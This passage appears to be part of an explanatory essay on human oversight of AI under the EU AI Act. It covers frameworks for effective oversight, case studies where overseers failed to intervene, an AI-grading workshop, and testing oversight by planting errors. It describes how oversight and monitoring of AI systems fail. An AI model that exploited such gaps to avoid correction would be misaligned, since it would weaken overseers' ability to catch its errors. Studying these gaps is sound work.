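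For some tasks, the list will leave out most of what matters. If an agent writes a report on a company's competitors, a display can show whether every source exists and whether the figures match those sources, but not that the report overlooked the most dangerous competitor. The supervisor has to know the industry and read the report to notice that. An organisation whose agents write 50 of these reports a day will have to decide which ones someone reads.

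## Would displays built this way meet legal demands for human oversight?

Such displays would help meet most of the demands of European law, but they would not be enough by themselves, because an overseer also needs authority, time and the will to step in. Article 14 of the main law, the EU's AI Act of 2024, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

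Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote the Article's list of what the system's provider has to enable overseers to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
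- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

### When the duties apply

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include grading students and some safety functions in electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though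 those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The systems in the earlier sections may not all count as high-risk. Under the amended rules, software meant only to assist users or optimise performance doesn't have a safety function. It can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, so the status of a grid planning tool may depend on what harm a bad plan could cause.

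Civil aviation is a special case because the European Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The air traffic controller's program would therefore probably face these demands through aviation law.

### Matching the list to the two frameworks

Each item on the list calls for a kind of knowledge, and a display can provide some of it:

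| What the overseer must be able to do | What they need to know | What a display can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Agent awareness, plus levels 1 and 2 for the work | The agent's known limits, and constraints calculated from a separate source of data |
| Stay aware of over-reliance | How well they are checking, which none of the three levels covers | Little directly, but visible constraints give people something to check advice against |
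| Interpret the output | Level 2: what the proposal means for the work | The proposal shown among the constraints, as in the solution space diagram |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Level 3: what will happen with and without it | The other safe options, and how long each remains available |
| Stop the system safely | Level 3: what will happen once it stops | Whether the work is in a state that someone can take over |

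Stopping safely is harder in some kinds of work than in others. A factory robot can stand still, but when an air traffic controller switches off the program that gives advisories, the aircraft keep flying. This is safe only if the controller already knows the traffic well enough to handle it alone, so a stop button is not much help to a controller who has lost track of the traffic.

The item on over-reliance requires only that people be aware of the tendency, and they can be aware of it and still give in to it. In one of the experiments with unmanned vehicles, a message telling people to check carefully didn't improve their decisions. Sterz and colleagues also find this item out of place, since over-reliance is only one of many psychological problems that affect overseers.

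They point out a more serious gap, which is that the list covers the system's output but never mentions its input. In the Delft experiment, the advice was wrong because an aircraft's reported position was wrong. A display could explain such advice perfectly, helping the controller interpret the output, without giving them any way to discover the false position. Article 14 requires overseers to be able to detect anomalies, which arguably covers this case, but a provider working through the list could easily miss it.

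### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues think the list lacks structure, since it puts something as concrete as a stop button next to a vague demand for understanding. They start instead from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives them no such power.
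- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or too bored to keep their mind on the task, may not be able to.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Suppose the program proposes the 20-degree turn that would leave two aircraft only 3.5 nautical miles apart. To prevent the turn, the controller must have a way to reject it, know that it is too small, be alert enough to act within 30 seconds, and have no strong reason to allow it.

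Situation awareness theory and ecological interface design mainly serve the second condition, epistemic access. Situation awareness theory describes much of what that access consists of, and ecological interface design is a way of providing it. They also help a little with the other conditions. An ecological display gives operators some causal power if they can act directly on it, and a display that keeps people involved in the work may help them stay attentive. But a controller who isn't allowed to reject advisories can't exercise effective oversight, however good the display is.

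The four conditions also affect who deserves blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible, though they warn against treating this as a legal definition. If they are right, an overseer whose screen hid an error, and who had no other way to discover it, isn't morally responsible for missing it. An accident report that lists "loss of situation awareness" as a cause should therefore include whether the information was available.

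### What no display can supply

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, published its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* in September 2025. The report describes several cases in which people were formally in charge but couldn't or didn't step in.

Some human overseers have lacked authority in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

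Other overseers lacked the will to intervene. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. According to the data protection supervisor, these staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system, so a better display would probably have changed little.

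An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the same conclusion. It involved 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom got recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

Whether a controller has enough time to assess an advisory depends partly on the display. If the controller can see at a glance that a turn is too small, 30 seconds may be enough. But the organisation decides how many advisories each controller handles, and no diagram will help much if a new advisory arrives every ten seconds.

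These cases show that oversight can fail for reasons unrelated to the display, but they don't show how often this happens. In the Polish case, which had several problems at once, the advisers also found it hard to judge from the system's output whether it was right about a particular person. A better display might have helped with that.

### Oversight beyond the operator's screen

Much of this is outside the operator's control, so other people have to be involved in oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the AI system, the people who use it, and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the people who watch the task layer for risks and intervene, along with their own tools and organisation. One person can belong to both layers, such as a controller who uses the program's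 advice but rejects it when it is bad.

Gaube and colleagues further divide oversight into three roles. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and can have the system redesigned or retrained, and compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts.

Some errors are much easier to see in one layer than in another. If the program's minimum separation is set to 3 nautical miles instead of 5, the controller may mistake a bad advisory for an isolated error. An engineer who looks at a month of advisories would see hundreds with a target separation below 5 miles, and could correct the setting. Both need to see the same constraint, but the engineer needs a display that covers weeks.

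Gaube and colleagues also say that to monitor well, each overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must be capable of acting, which includes having the authority and willingness to do so, and a suitable action must be feasible at that moment. The two frameworks can help with all three monitoring requirements, but much less with intervention.

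Gaube and colleagues tried out their approach by filling in a template for four kinds of work. For air traffic control, they noted that oversight might fail because of unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors, or because of the controllers' heavy workload. The exercise seems useful for finding such problems early, but it doesn't show that filling in the template improves oversight.

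### Experts asked to oversee an AI grader

People may also misunderstand what overseeing involves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that a language model had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Most of them began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and it removed most of the benefit of having an AI grader. On reflection, they thought it made more sense to check only some answers, such as those with full marks or none, or those where a harsh mark would make a student fail.

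One participant said the layout had made them fall back into old grading habits. When the groups designed their own interfaces on paper, two groups deliberately left out an accept or reject button for each test, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. This suggests that a display can mislead people about their job even when all its information is correct.

The participants wanted to understand their role and the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with colleagues or the AI. The wish for meaningful work is relevant to whether overseers have fitting intentions. One participant looked for undeserved points because this seemed efficient, but felt bad about lowering students' marks. Another tried to prevent students from failing unfairly and had a better experience. If overseers generally prefer to look for errors that are pleasant to correct, they will probably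 miss more of the other errors.

Faas and colleagues studied how people experienced the task, so their workshops can't show which approach catches the most errors. Three of the four groups wanted to see how confident the AI was. Showing this would direct overseers to the marks the AI was unsure of, but it would also draw their attention away from mistakes the AI made with confidence.

An ecological display for grading could apply the rule that equivalent answers deserve equal marks by grouping similar answers and highlighting groups whose marks differ. If two nearly identical answers got 4 and 7 points, at least one mark would be wrong, and the overseer could see this without grading all 82 answers again. But if the AI had misread the question and marked every answer too harshly, the marks would look consistent. Someone would still have to grade a sample by hand to catch that error.

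### What evidence could a provider offer?

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but it does not specify a detection rate or a test. Technical standards could fill this gap. In 2024, Sterz and colleagues found that work on these standards was still at an early stage and limited to a few general guidelines. The EU's data protection supervisor later called for standard ways to measure how well oversight works, and in July 2026 the European Union gave the delay in the standards as one reason for postponing the duties. Even when a standard is finished, following it would create only a presumption that a provider complies, so courts may still have to decide what "effective" means.

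Planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for language-model agents, would provide the most direct evidence here too. Airport security already does something similar with Threat Image Projection, which the supervisor's paper recommends as a model. The software adds fictional threats to X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they caught them.

A provider could run such a test before selling a system. Suppose controllers reject 9 of 10 unsafe advisories in a simulator. If the trials are independent, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%. If they reject 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%. The provider should also report how many good advisories the controllers rejected, and how a second group did with an ordinary display.

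The result also depends on which errors the provider plants. A convincing test would include bad choices, wrong settings and false data that reaches both the program and the display. The errors should also be fairly rare, as they are in real use, so the test has to be long. If one advisory in 200 is unsafe, it takes 20,000 advisories to get 100 unsafe ones.

Awareness questions can help explain the misses, but they can't replace the detection rate. The rate at which people follow the system can't replace it either. An audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean the system is usually right or that officers rarely question it.

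The provider's simulator can't show whether overseers will have enough authority, time and motivation at work. Deployers would have to test that by planting errors in the normal workload, with safeguards to keep missed errors from causing harm. An overseer who catches and stops a planted error must have met all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, at least on that occasion. When overseers miss errors, the deployer has to find out which condition wasn't met, and the remedy may be fewer cases per person or a different manager rather than a new display.
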